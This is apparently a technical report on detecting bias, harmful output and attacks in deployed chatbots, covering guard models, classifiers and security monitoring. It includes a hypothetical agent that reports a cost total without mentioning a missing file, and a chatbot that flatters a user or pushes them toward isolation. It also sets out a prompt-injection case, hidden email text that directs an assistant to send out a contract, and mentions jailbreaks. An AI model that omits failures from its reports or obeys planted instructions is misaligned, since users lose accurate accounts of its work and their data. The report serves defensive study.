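| Asian and white | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
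| Black and white | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o's ratings are a good substitute for human judgment on gender but a poor one for stereotypes about Hispanic users. The finding that racial stereotypes were rarer is therefore less certain than the gender result. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that other companies' models were not substantially better graders, although Llama's agreement with human raters on the Hispanic comparison was twice GPT-4o's. All of these figures are rough because the gender test used only 50 pairs and the race tests had a similar design.

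### Why later studies went beyond names

Later tests with names also found little bias. *EconEvals* (2025) gave six models 36 user names in a test of how patient their economic choices were. Race made no significant difference in any model. Gender made a difference only in Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 13.0% on impatience for women's names and 12.3% for men's.

Users reveal information about themselves through more than their names, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect bias linked to writing style or choice of topic. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) instead took 8,011 real chats from users who had reported their demographic details, and placed each chat before questions about health, law, politics, benefits and pay. In some of these areas, Llama 3 and Qwen3 responded differently to Black and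 white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Both models also recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users.

These differences were statistically significant but not necessarily large. Kearney and colleagues measured small shifts in the probability of "yes" and "no", and for health and law they picked the questions on which each model was least certain. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) largely repeated the test on three other models and recorded the models' actual answers. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $360. On the yes/no questions, at most 2.5 answers in 50 differed. Individual conversations could change a salary recommendation by up to $20,000.

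The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. The models may not have recognised the groups at all. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to identify users' traits from their conversations, it did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven traits. A group could still receive worse advice on average if its members more often discussed topics that drew worse advice, but a correction aimed at race or gender might then miss the cause.

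Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the choice of cue matters. They sent 14.8 million requests for advice to three models, including GPT-5.2, and signalled the user's race or gender through a name, a past conversation or an explicit label. For race, they also rewrote requests in African American English. Names and past conversations produced little average difference between responses to Black and white users, but dialect and explicit labels often produced a difference.

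The direction of the difference also changed with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues pointed clearly in opposite directions, for both race and gender. A test with a single cue would have given a different result from the majority of cues about which group did better in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. OpenAI's low rates for names therefore cannot rule out bias from other cues.

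Using dialect to signal race has its own drawback, because rewriting a request in dialect also changes its grammar and reading level. One of the models, OLMo 2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. Whether a model responds to race or to grammar, users who write in dialect are affected, but the remedy may differ. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each separately.

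### Political bias in ChatGPT's traffic

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that needs only one answer at a time. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several views are legitimate and the user did not ask for only one
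- refusing a political question without good reason

OpenAI tested its models for political bias on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with the questions on each topic worded from five political perspectives. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI then applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

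That percentage covers every response, including help with code and recipes. If 1% of responses concerned politics, nearly 1% of those could be biased without the total reaching 0.01%. OpenAI's post doesn't give the share of responses that were political or the score at which an answer counted as biased. The cut-off matters because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

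Independent tests use only political questions, and their results look very different. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in a *Washington Post* test, GPT-5.5 gave exclusively left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. If GPT-5.5 behaved this way in ordinary use, and OpenAI's grader counted each such answer as biased, the share of all responses graded as biased could stay below 0.01% only if fewer than about one response in 8,000 answered such a question.

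Part of the gap probably comes from the test. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that the *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Still, Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer is not always a fault.

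Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, compare pairs of political topics much as OpenAI compared names. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique when they asked it to criticise Christianity, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms. Either answer might seem reasonable without the other to compare it with.

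Each model gets two scores, one for whether its rhetoric is equally favourable to both topics and one for how helpful its answers are. A model can do well on the first by hedging everything and on the second by adopting whatever stance the user requests. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for even rhetoric and 76.3% for helpfulness. No commercial model scored above 47.4% for even rhetoric. Training a small open model on about 1,000 prompts raised its even-rhetoric score from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness rose too.

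Pairs of topics are harder to interpret than pairs of names. In a test that compares names, Ashley and Anthony make the same request, but two religions or two presidents have different histories, so a fair model may describe them differently. The result depends on which topics the researchers treat as counterparts.

The form of the question can change the apparent direction of the bias. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire, and they generally agreed most with parties on the left. But when eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, most agreed more with centrist parties. Language mattered for some of them: GPT-5.4 was 98% consistent across the four national languages, but Mistral's model was only 50% consistent.

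Testers also disagree about particular chatbots. A Forum AI study, described in News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), found that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, but in the *Post*'s test its one-sided answers more often favoured the left. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral.

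### What can run on live traffic

An inline check can catch slurs and open stereotypes because the evidence is in the answer. A grader like OpenAI's for political bias also needs only one answer, so an operator can run it on a sample of live traffic. It can detect when the model presents a political opinion as its own, but it cannot show whether the model would have answered the opposite question more warmly.

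A paired comparison requires generating answers that no user requested. For each request and each pair of groups, Eloundou and colleagues generated answers for two names per group. This produced four answers and four comparisons, each graded in both orders, for a total of eight gradings. Doing this for every live conversation would be slow and expensive, but an operator can run it on stored requests every week or after each update. If the requests and the grader stay the same, a rise in the net rate points to a change in the chatbot or to chance.

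Comparing the answers that men and women receive in live traffic would not replace these tests, because the two groups ask about different things and would get different answers even if the chatbot ignored gender.

### When the grader is biased

A monitor for bias can itself treat groups differently. Many toxicity classifiers were trained on posts that people had labelled as offensive or harmless. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early evidence, including a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Some of the bias came from the labellers, who marked significantly fewer of these tweets as offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect. A classifier may also treat a word for a group of people as a sign of abuse if the word appears mainly in abusive training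 examples.

More recent tests have found similar problems:

- SpanEmo, a model that detects emotions, had a false positive rate of 25% on text with few features of African American English and 60% on text with many, according to *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025). On this dialect, the best models in the study wrongly detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often.
- *How AI Fails* (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely available toxicity classifier, and concluded that it penalises one dialect more than another at any threshold.
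- Reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, were on average 4 percentage points less accurate on text in African American English, according to research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

A grader can also miss more harm in some languages than in others. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the guard model ShieldGemma-27B missed nearly all misinformation prompts in every language, marking 6% as unsafe in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo.

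*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that comparing two texts at once increases dialect bias, which is a concern for any paired test that uses dialect as its cue.

Researchers have tried tuning models on more diverse text. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* compared GPT-4o mini with Latimer, a model tuned this way, and found that the tuning made results fairer on text rich in dialect without adding major errors elsewhere. Writing better instructions takes fewer resources than tuning. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of bias over several turns of conversation, gives its grader a specific biased opinion and asks whether a statement supports it. It also instructs the grader not to mark a statement as biased merely because it mentions a protected group.

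*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) measures political bias with graders from several companies, because most leading models lean left and might overlook the same bias. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to grade every model, including GPT-5.5 itself. The models' ranking stayed the same when they tried other graders. That supports the comparison between models, but the percentages depend on how much unevenness the grader tolerates.

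### What a developer's own figures can establish

OpenAI can test ChatGPT on real user requests, which outsiders generally cannot do. Outsiders can imitate the written profiles in which users give ChatGPT their names, but they cannot fully reproduce its memory feature, which can also store names. In Eloundou and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were about twice as high with memory as with a written profile. An outside test could therefore underestimate the bias in ChatGPT.

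Outsiders also cannot check the main results. OpenAI cannot publish its users' messages, so other researchers can repeat the name study's method but not its exact measurements. The same applies to the estimate of political bias in live traffic, for which OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the grader and drew the sample.

The company's comparisons between its models are more informative than its absolute rates, since every model is asked the same questions and scored by the same grader. But the grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models that scored best, and researchers have criticised letting models evaluate their own output. A grader from another company, or human ratings of the same answers, would show whether the 30% improvement depended on the choice of grader.

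Neither study measured how the differences affected users, such as whether a stereotyped answer changed anyone's choice of career. Both also left out much of what people use ChatGPT for. The name study covered only English text, two genders and four racial groups. The political evaluation focused on US English and excluded answers that rely on web search, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

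## Detecting harmful or unethical output as it is generated

A message that encourages suicide is harmful by itself, so software can judge it without comparing many answers, which is usually necessary to detect bias in a chatbot. The software may be able to stop the message before the user has read it all. To do this, it needs a rule precise enough for a classifier and must apply it while the chatbot is still writing.

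### From a norm to a threshold

Developers turn a norm such as "do not help people to hurt themselves" into a written policy divided into categories. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose policy has nine categories. The suicide and self-harm category covers text that advocates or encourages either, or gives details of methods. Another category, "unethical acts", ranges from discrimination to insults. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) uses a much finer policy, with 46 parts and 2,940 subcategories. Seventeen of the parts describe harmless content.

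The guard model learns the policy from labelled examples. The Qwen Team collected more than 1.19 million prompts and answers. People labelled some of them, and several language models voted on the labels for others. Some examples come in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard does not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign.

Pairing harmless examples with harmful ones also matters when training a guard to judge answers. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as harmless without adding a harmful answer to match each one. The guard's false positive rate halved, but it started to treat whole topics as safe, and its recall, the share of harmful answers it caught, fell by 17 percentage points.

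After training, the guard gives each text a probability for each category, and the monitor compares each probability with a threshold. *PGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, describes a guard with 29 categories and a separate threshold for each. If an operator set the thresholds at 0.4 for self-harm and 0.9 for copyright (invented figures), an answer that scored 0.5 on both would raise a flag only for self-harm.

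### One answer, two verdicts

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous for an adult, and it gives a figure and advises calling the emergency services after an overdose. A wellbeing app for teenagers might ban any such figure because some users who ask will be at risk, while a hospital's reference tool might allow it because nurses need it to treat patients. Both policies are reasonable, so whether a guard should flag the answer depends on which policy it enforces.

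Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial". In strict mode the guard treats controversial text as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. To assign the label, the Qwen Team trained two versions of a classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Texts on which the two disagreed were labelled controversial, so the label is only a rough guide to whether people would disagree.

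The choice of mode has a large effect on test results. Researchers usually score guards by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72 on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the F1 of one Qwen3Guard model on two sets of prompts that different organisations labelled.

| Test | Strict mode | Loose mode |
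|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |

The people who labelled Aegis apparently followed a stricter policy than those who labelled OpenAI's set. A guard that applies its own policy well can therefore still get a low score because the test's labels are based on a different policy.

Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors made by an intermediate version of their guard to estimate how many were real mistakes. About 67% were, while 19% came from wrong labels in the test and 18% from disagreements about policy (some errors had two causes). The developers judged these cases against their own policy, which probably favours their guard, but the result suggests that small differences in F1 mean little.

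### Judging the prompt, the finished answer or the answer in progress

The earliest check examines only the user's prompt, before the chatbot writes anything. It is fast, but it has to predict what the answer will contain. A harmless question about pesticide toxicity could lead to an answer that gives instructions for making a pesticide several paragraphs in. A question that sounds dangerous could also get a safe answer.

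A check that includes the finished answer has much more evidence than a check on the prompt alone. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen3Guard model with GPT-4o as the chatbot. When the guard read only the prompt, 26.2% of sensitive but harmless requests ended in a refusal, and 55.7% of jailbreak attempts succeeded. When the same guard also read the finished answer, the figures fell to 17.1% and 30.3%.

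However, most chatbots display an answer as they generate it, so the user may read the harmful part before a guard has checked the whole answer. The operator could hide the answer until the check is complete, but then the user would have to wait longer to see any of it.

A streaming guard checks a chatbot's answer while it is being written. Some guards check every token, which is a word or part of a word. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single token carries too little meaning and that a guard should check one sentence at a time. Its system holds each new sentence in a hidden buffer and shows the user only sentences that have passed. While the guard checks one sentence, the chatbot writes the next.

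Qwen3Guard, SentGuard and HaloGuard 2.0 are separate models that read the chatbot's text. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a small classifier to the chatbot itself. The classifier reads the numbers the chatbot computes internally when choosing each token. PGuard does the same. Both need little extra computation because they reuse work the chatbot has already done, but they require access to the chatbot's internals. A company that rents a closed model over the internet could not add one itself.

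### How a streaming guard decides to stop

A streaming guard scores the answer after each token, estimating the probability that the text so far is harmful. HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer if one score reaches 0.975 or if two scores in a row reach 0.70. Scores can jump briefly for no good reason, and requiring two in a row at the lower threshold makes such a jump less likely to stop the answer.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
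|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The guard ignores the isolated 0.74 and stops the answer at the fifth token. The higher threshold is for very short answers. The version of HaloGuard for 17 languages has no such threshold and needs three high scores in a row, so it cannot flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

Streaming adds two kinds of error to the usual false positives and missed violations. The guard can stop an answer that would have stayed harmless. Wang and colleagues give the example of a guard that blocks an answer at the word "overdose" although the answer is about preventing one. The guard can also stop a harmful answer too late, after the harmful part is on the screen. Lowering the threshold makes late stops rarer but premature stops more common.

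Checking every token also creates many chances for a false alarm. If a guard had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each token, independently of the others, it would wrongly stop about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. Real scores are not independent, but the problem still appears in tests. Li and colleagues measured an earlier guard, ShieldHead, on answers to prompts from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. Its F1 was 58.5 when only the score at the last token counted, but 33.1 when any flagged token stopped the answer. Kelp, whose training penalises scores that jump around or fall after rising, had an F1 that barely changed, from 84.6 to 83.3.

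FreoStream reduces premature stops by checking each flag a second time. When the guard flags a token, a second version of the same model predicts roughly how the answer will continue and reasons about whether the whole is harmful. The system stops the answer only if this second check confirms the flag. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, the system refused 7.2% of harmless requests on average across four tests (OR-Bench-Hard-1K, FalseReject, MORBench and OverBench), compared with 28.4% for the guard it was built on. Without the second check, the rate was 28.7%, no better than the original guard. The second check let slightly more jailbreaks through, 12.5% instead of 12.0%.

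The second check runs while the chatbot continues to write. This avoids a pause, but if the first flag was correct, more harmful text may reach the user before the second check finishes. Wang and colleagues measured total running time but did not report how much harmful text got through during the second check.

### Comparing the six guards

The table gives F1 scores on two widely used tests. BeaverTails consists of questions and answers that people have labeled for safety. WildGuardTest includes many safe answers to prompts that sound harmful. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is a rough guide to how much it costs to run.

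| Guard | What has to run | BeaverTails | WildGuardTest | Reported delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Separate model, 8 billion parameters | 85.9 | 77.0 | Running time grows in step with answer length |
| SentGuard | Separate model, 4 billion | 81.2 | 80.0 | 36 milliseconds per answer |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Separate model, 0.8 billion | 83.0 | 71.9 | 24 milliseconds per token, for 64 answers at once |
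| PGuard | Add-on to a chatbot with 9 billion | 83.5 | 73.4 | Chatbot writes 1.3–1.6% fewer tokens per second |
| Kelp | Add-on with 20 million | Not tested | 83.3 | 0.42 milliseconds per token |
| FreoStream | Two models, 0.6 billion each | Not tested | Not tested | Similar to its base guard |

These scores do not give a fair ranking. SentGuard's scores are for finished answers. Kelp's score comes from answers its own chatbot wrote to WildGuard prompts, whereas the others judged stored answers from other models. Li and colleagues argue that their method is more realistic because a guard in use has to judge the text of the model it protects. For this purpose, they built a benchmark of 268,000 prompts and answers from ten chatbots. Another language model provided most of the labels.

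Even tests with the same name can differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its largest streaming guard an F1 of 64.6 on SafeRLHF, another set of answers with safety labels, while *PGuard* gives the same guard 93.0. A gap this large must come from different samples, labels or scoring rules.

This affects HaloGuard 2.0's main claim, that it beats every other open streaming guard on average across six tests (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest-Response, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest). Its average F1 is 83.6, compared with 81.0 for the best streaming Qwen3Guard. Much of that 2.6-point lead comes from SafeRLHF, where HaloGuard's developers took the Qwen3Guard scores from Qwen's report. Without SafeRLHF, the lead shrinks to 0.4 points. The developers also based some of their training data on the kinds of mistakes an earlier version made on these same tests, so HaloGuard may do less well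 on new material.

HaloGuard takes about 24 milliseconds to reach each verdict. Its reported figure of 0.37 milliseconds per token, lower than Kelp's 0.42, comes from dividing that time among 64 answers checked simultaneously. Users notice the delay only if the chatbot writes each token faster than HaloGuard can check it.

SentGuard's 36-millisecond delay comes from a simulation with answers of about 160 tokens. It applies to chatbots that write up to 160 tokens per second, because the guard can finish one check before the next piece of text is ready. At 320 tokens per second, the delay was about 103 milliseconds. If the chatbot had to pause for each check, the delay would be 576 milliseconds. The first words also appear a little later, since the user sees nothing until the first piece has passed its check.

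The add-on guards' saving in computing is clearer than their gain in accuracy. On a chatbot with 122 billion parameters, PGuard reduced output by 0.82% to 2.26%, depending on its design and prompt length. By contrast, *PGuard* estimates that running a second large model as a guard can raise total computing to as much as 2.7 times that of the chatbot alone.

Most of these tests contain far more harmful text than ordinary traffic does. *PGuard* also reports how often guards flag text that should be harmless. Its versions flagged about 0.2% of answers to simple instructions in the Alpaca dataset, but 4.4–5.4% of answers in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. WildChat may contain real violations, so some of those flags may have been correct. If none were, a service with a million answers a day would get around 50,000 false alarms a day at these rates.

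### When a guard can pass without reading the answer

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful prompts with harmful answers and 100 harmless prompts with harmless answers. A guard that reads only the prompts could classify every answer correctly. Real tests also include refusals and other safe answers to harmful prompts, but relying on the prompts can still raise a guard's score.

Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of their guard had learned to rely on the prompt. They had trained it on 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were harmful. Almost 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, because models that comply with a harmful request tend to do so immediately. The guard could therefore predict most labels from the prompt.

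They built 332 pairs of answers to expose the shortcut. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. A guard that read the answers should have flagged only the harmful one.

| Result for the first version | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flagged only the harmful answer | 13.9% |
| Flagged both | 45.8% |
| Flagged neither | 40.4% |
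| Flagged only the safe answer | 0% |

In 86% of pairs, the guard gave both answers the same verdict. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began. Yet it averaged an F1 of 72.8 on the six standard tests, higher than some well-known guards that read the complete answer.

The developers then trained a copy on 106,043 new answers, arranged in pairs. About half of the harmful ones began with safe text. In an early attempt, the safe and harmful answers came from different models. The guard's accuracy on pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 on the standard tests hardly moved. The developers think the guard had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style. In later rounds, the same model wrote both answers.

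The released guard is an average of the old and new versions. In one round of training, the average had a higher F1 on the standard tests than the new version alone (81.0 compared with 76.3), but it caught fewer of the answers that turned harmful partway (47.6% compared with 72.6%). A developer who chose by F1 alone would pick the guard that was worse at catching harm that starts late.

A test in which harm starts at the first word also hides the two errors that streaming adds, which are flagging an answer before the harm appears and flagging it too late. In such a test, a guard that flags a harmful answer immediately is neither early nor late, because the harm is already there.

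Some high early-detection rates are hard to interpret because they could reflect either quick recognition of harmful text or a good guess from the prompt. *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the harmful answers it caught were flagged within the first tenth of their length. Across five tests, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences. One of those tests was the developers' own, but on the other four SentGuard averaged 90.7%, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard's largest streaming model.

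There is some evidence that SentGuard's flags depend on more than the prompt. It wrongly flagged only 4.5% of the safe answers in WildGuardTest and 4.6% of those in XSTest, which consists largely of safe answers to prompts that sound dangerous. A guard that relied on the prompt would probably have flagged many more. The Qwen Team tested timing more directly by asking people to mark the first harmful sentence in each of 813 answers. Qwen3Guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. This test would be easy, though, if the first harmful sentence was usually the first sentence of the answer.

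The Qwen Team also tested the guard on 569 answers that included the model's reasoning, the working notes some models write before they reply. The guard detected harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Reasoning is long and informal, and a model may discuss a harmful request at length before refusing it. HaloGuard's developers left reasoning out of their training data for now.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

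Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures from running its constitutional classifiers on real traffic. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. In the first version, from 2025, the output classifier scored each token and stopped the answer when the score crossed a threshold.

That version was effective, but according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the company's paper on the next version, acknowledges that these increases made the first version less practical to deploy.

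The newer system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or about 500 requests per million instead of 3,800. It also uses a fortieth of the computing power of the baseline exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. That baseline differs in design from the 2025 version, so dividing 23.7% by 40 would not give the new system's added computation.

Most of the saving in compute comes from two changes. First, classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. Second, some of the classifiers are linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal numbers. This is a simpler form of the approach in Kelp and PGuard.

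A low refusal rate shows that the system rarely interferes with users, but not that it catches harmful answers, since a guard that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. The evidence for that comes from red-teaming. Anthropic's main concern is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works for many requests. Participants in a bug bounty programme for the first version found one. Testers have spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newer system, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports strong protection. The refusal rate and the red-teaming results both come from the developer.

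### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Some harm builds up over many messages, none of which breaks a rule on its own. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that friends have stopped calling. Over several weeks, the chatbot agrees that the friends do not care, suggests not contacting them, and finally tells the user that nobody else understands. A guard that scored these replies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 against a threshold of 0.7 would flag none of them. If the user began to talk about suicide, a reply such as "I understand why you feel that way" might also pass, although it could sound like encouragement after the earlier messages.

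The obvious remedy is to give the guard the earlier messages. Qwen3Guard receives the conversation so far when it judges the latest message. Anthropic's newer classifiers also judge each answer in the context of the full conversation, because the company's testers got past the first version, which examined answers in isolation. The testers' results are the strongest published evidence that context helps, but they concern people trying to extract forbidden information. In the example above, the user is the victim and has no harmful plan for the guard to detect.

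Guards can also read only a limited amount of context. HaloGuard 2.0 reads one prompt and one answer, and its developers trained it on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words. They list scoring whole conversations as future work. Kelp and some versions of PGuard keep a running memory of risk, so weak signs can add up, as CUSUM adds up small gaps in fairness. But this memory covers only one answer. It starts from a summary of the preceding text, without a record of how risky each earlier reply was. If a user opens a new chat every day, a guard that reads only the current chat cannot detect a pattern across those chats.

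A guard also needs examples of the pattern it should detect. BeaverTails, WildGuardTest and the other tests in the comparison label the safety of individual answers. A high F1 on them is therefore little evidence that a guard can detect manipulation or encouragement of self-harm that develops over many turns.

### Flattery and omissions

Flattery is difficult to detect for a different reason. If a chatbot calls a business plan brilliant, a classifier can detect the praise, but whether it is flattery depends on how good the plan is. A guard that flagged all praise would be useless, and none of Qwen3Guard's categories mentions flattery.

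A better test would be to present the same plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether the verdict changed, much as tests for bias compare answers. Like other paired comparisons, this suits stored requests better than live traffic. OpenAI's grader for political bias covers one kind of flattery, amplifying the user's political stance, but the company's published estimate does not show how common this fault is on its own.

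Omissions are even harder for a guard that scores tokens to catch, because the problem lies in text the model never wrote. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to add up a year's costs from 12 monthly files, but the March file is missing. The agent adds up the other 11 and reports the total without mentioning March. Each word of the report is harmless, and the total is correct for those 11 files, but the company now has the wrong figure for the year.

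The agent's activity log would show a failed attempt to open the March file, but HaloGuard 2.0 does not read such logs. It checks an agent's actions and retrieved documents only if they appear in the text of the answer, though its developers plan to add scoring of tool calls. Qwen3Guard and SentGuard also evaluate text, and their published tests do not measure whether a report left something out.

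A monitor with access to the log could look for errors missing from the report, but many errors do not matter. Few users would want to hear that an agent failed to download a file if it succeeded on the second attempt. The monitor would have to identify which errors changed the result, which requires the user's request as well as the log.

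## Detecting attacks and security failures in running systems

An agent's log can also reveal that an outsider has taken control of the agent. Ordinary security software looks for malicious code, stolen passwords and connections to suspicious machines, but an attack on a language model may involve none of these. In a prompt injection, the model does the damage using its own legitimate access. If the model emails a confidential file to a stranger, the mail server records only that an authorised account sent a message.

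Attackers can also target many parts of a deployed AI system. Rao and colleagues point out that such a system combines a model, whose behaviour varies, with cloud servers, tools, classifiers and users. A security monitor therefore needs to collect evidence at several points between the incoming text and the company's network.

Three kinds of check can run at each point. A rule flags anything that matches a known pattern, such as the format of a card number. A trained classifier, such as a guard model, scores how likely something is to be an attack. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a user or system and flags departures from it.

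| Point of observation | Known-pattern rule | Trained classifier | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Invisible text, wording from known attacks | Text that tries to instruct the model | A format this sender has never used |
| Retrieved data | Material from outside the company | Instructions inside files or search results | A file that turns up for unrelated questions |
| Outgoing text | Card numbers, access keys, links to unapproved sites | Confidential content | Far more data than usual |
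| Tool requests | A tool or recipient not on the approved list | An action that does not serve the user's request | A sequence of actions this assistant rarely takes |
| Network and accounts | Connections to forbidden addresses | Traffic that resembles past intrusions | A jump in volume, or a login from a new place |

Suppose an employee has an AI assistant that can read her email, search the company's files and send messages. One morning she asks it only to summarize her new mail. An email from a supplier contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send her latest contract to an outside address.

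### Incoming messages and retrieved files

A rule can compare the email text the model receives with the text the user sees on screen, and flag any difference. But companies often hide a line of preview text in their newsletters, so the rule would also flag plenty of harmless mail. It would also miss malicious instructions in visible text. A list of phrases from known attacks would miss attacks that use new wording.

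A classifier handles new wording better because it assesses the purpose of the text. But work email is full of genuine instructions to people, such as "Please forward this to accounts", and the classifier has to distinguish these from instructions to the assistant. It is also less reliable on kinds of attack missing from its training examples. An anomaly detector might flag Priya's email because this supplier had never sent hidden text before. It would probably miss an attack in an ordinary-looking message from the same supplier, and it might flag the first email from every new supplier.

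One check on arrival is not enough, because the email stays in the mailbox. Three weeks later Priya might ask about the supplier's prices, and the search function would pass the old message to the model. A second check at that point can use a detector that has improved since the email arrived. It also covers material that never arrived as a message. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* describes weaknesses that the security firm Tenable found in Google's Gemini assistant. One involved planting instructions for a version of Gemini that helps customers manage cloud services. A company that scanned only its email would have missed this.

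The simplest rule for retrieved data marks everything from outside the company as untrusted, but it misses outside text that an employee has pasted into an internal document. The classifier has the same weaknesses here as it did with the inbox, and it must process more text for each request. An anomaly detector can flag a planted file that turns up in answers to unrelated questions. However, it can also flag a staff handbook for the same reason, and it will miss a planted file on one narrow subject.

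### Outgoing text and tool requests

If both checks fail, the assistant may write a message that contains the contract. A rule can detect a bank account number or an access key by its fixed format, but a paragraph describing the contract's prices has no fixed format. A classifier may recognise the prices as confidential, but whether sending them is a leak depends on the recipient, since Priya might properly send the same paragraph to her lawyer. An anomaly detector is better suited to detecting bulk theft than the leak of one short secret.

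A chatbot can leak data through its answers as well as by email. If an answer includes a link or an image from an outside site, the request for that link or image can carry information to the site. Operators therefore check both the words and the web addresses in an answer.

The evidence in Priya's case is clearest when the assistant tries to use its email tool. She wanted a summary, which does not require sending anything. A classifier that receives both her request and the proposed action can flag the mismatch without identifying the hidden text. A rule that asks Priya to confirm any message to a new outside address would also stop the assistant from sending the contract.

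Both checks weaken as the user's request becomes broader. If Priya had told the assistant to deal with her mail, sending a contract to a supplier might be part of the job. The confirmation rule would also miss a message that went to an approved address for a bad reason. An anomaly detector could compare the action with what the assistant usually does, but it would have little past activity to compare against in the first weeks, and Priya's work may change.

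### Network and account activity

A company can also detect attacks in which each request looks harmless by monitoring connections and accounts, without reading any of the text. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) reports that one session sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to collect answers for training a cheaper copy. A guard model that checked these prompts one at a time would probably have flagged few, if any, but a simple limit on the number of requests would have been enough. The same prompts spread across many accounts would be harder to notice.

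Account activity matters most when the attacker does not need to trick the model. In 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used tool that connects a company's software to several model providers. The Next Web reports that this could expose the secret keys that give access to those providers. Someone with a stolen key can send ordinary requests. A monitor might flag a new location or a sudden rise in use, but it would probably miss a thief who used the key sparingly, and it would sometimes flag a travelling employee. By contrast, a classifier trained on earlier intrusions may detect a familiar method even when it is used sparingly, but miss a new one.

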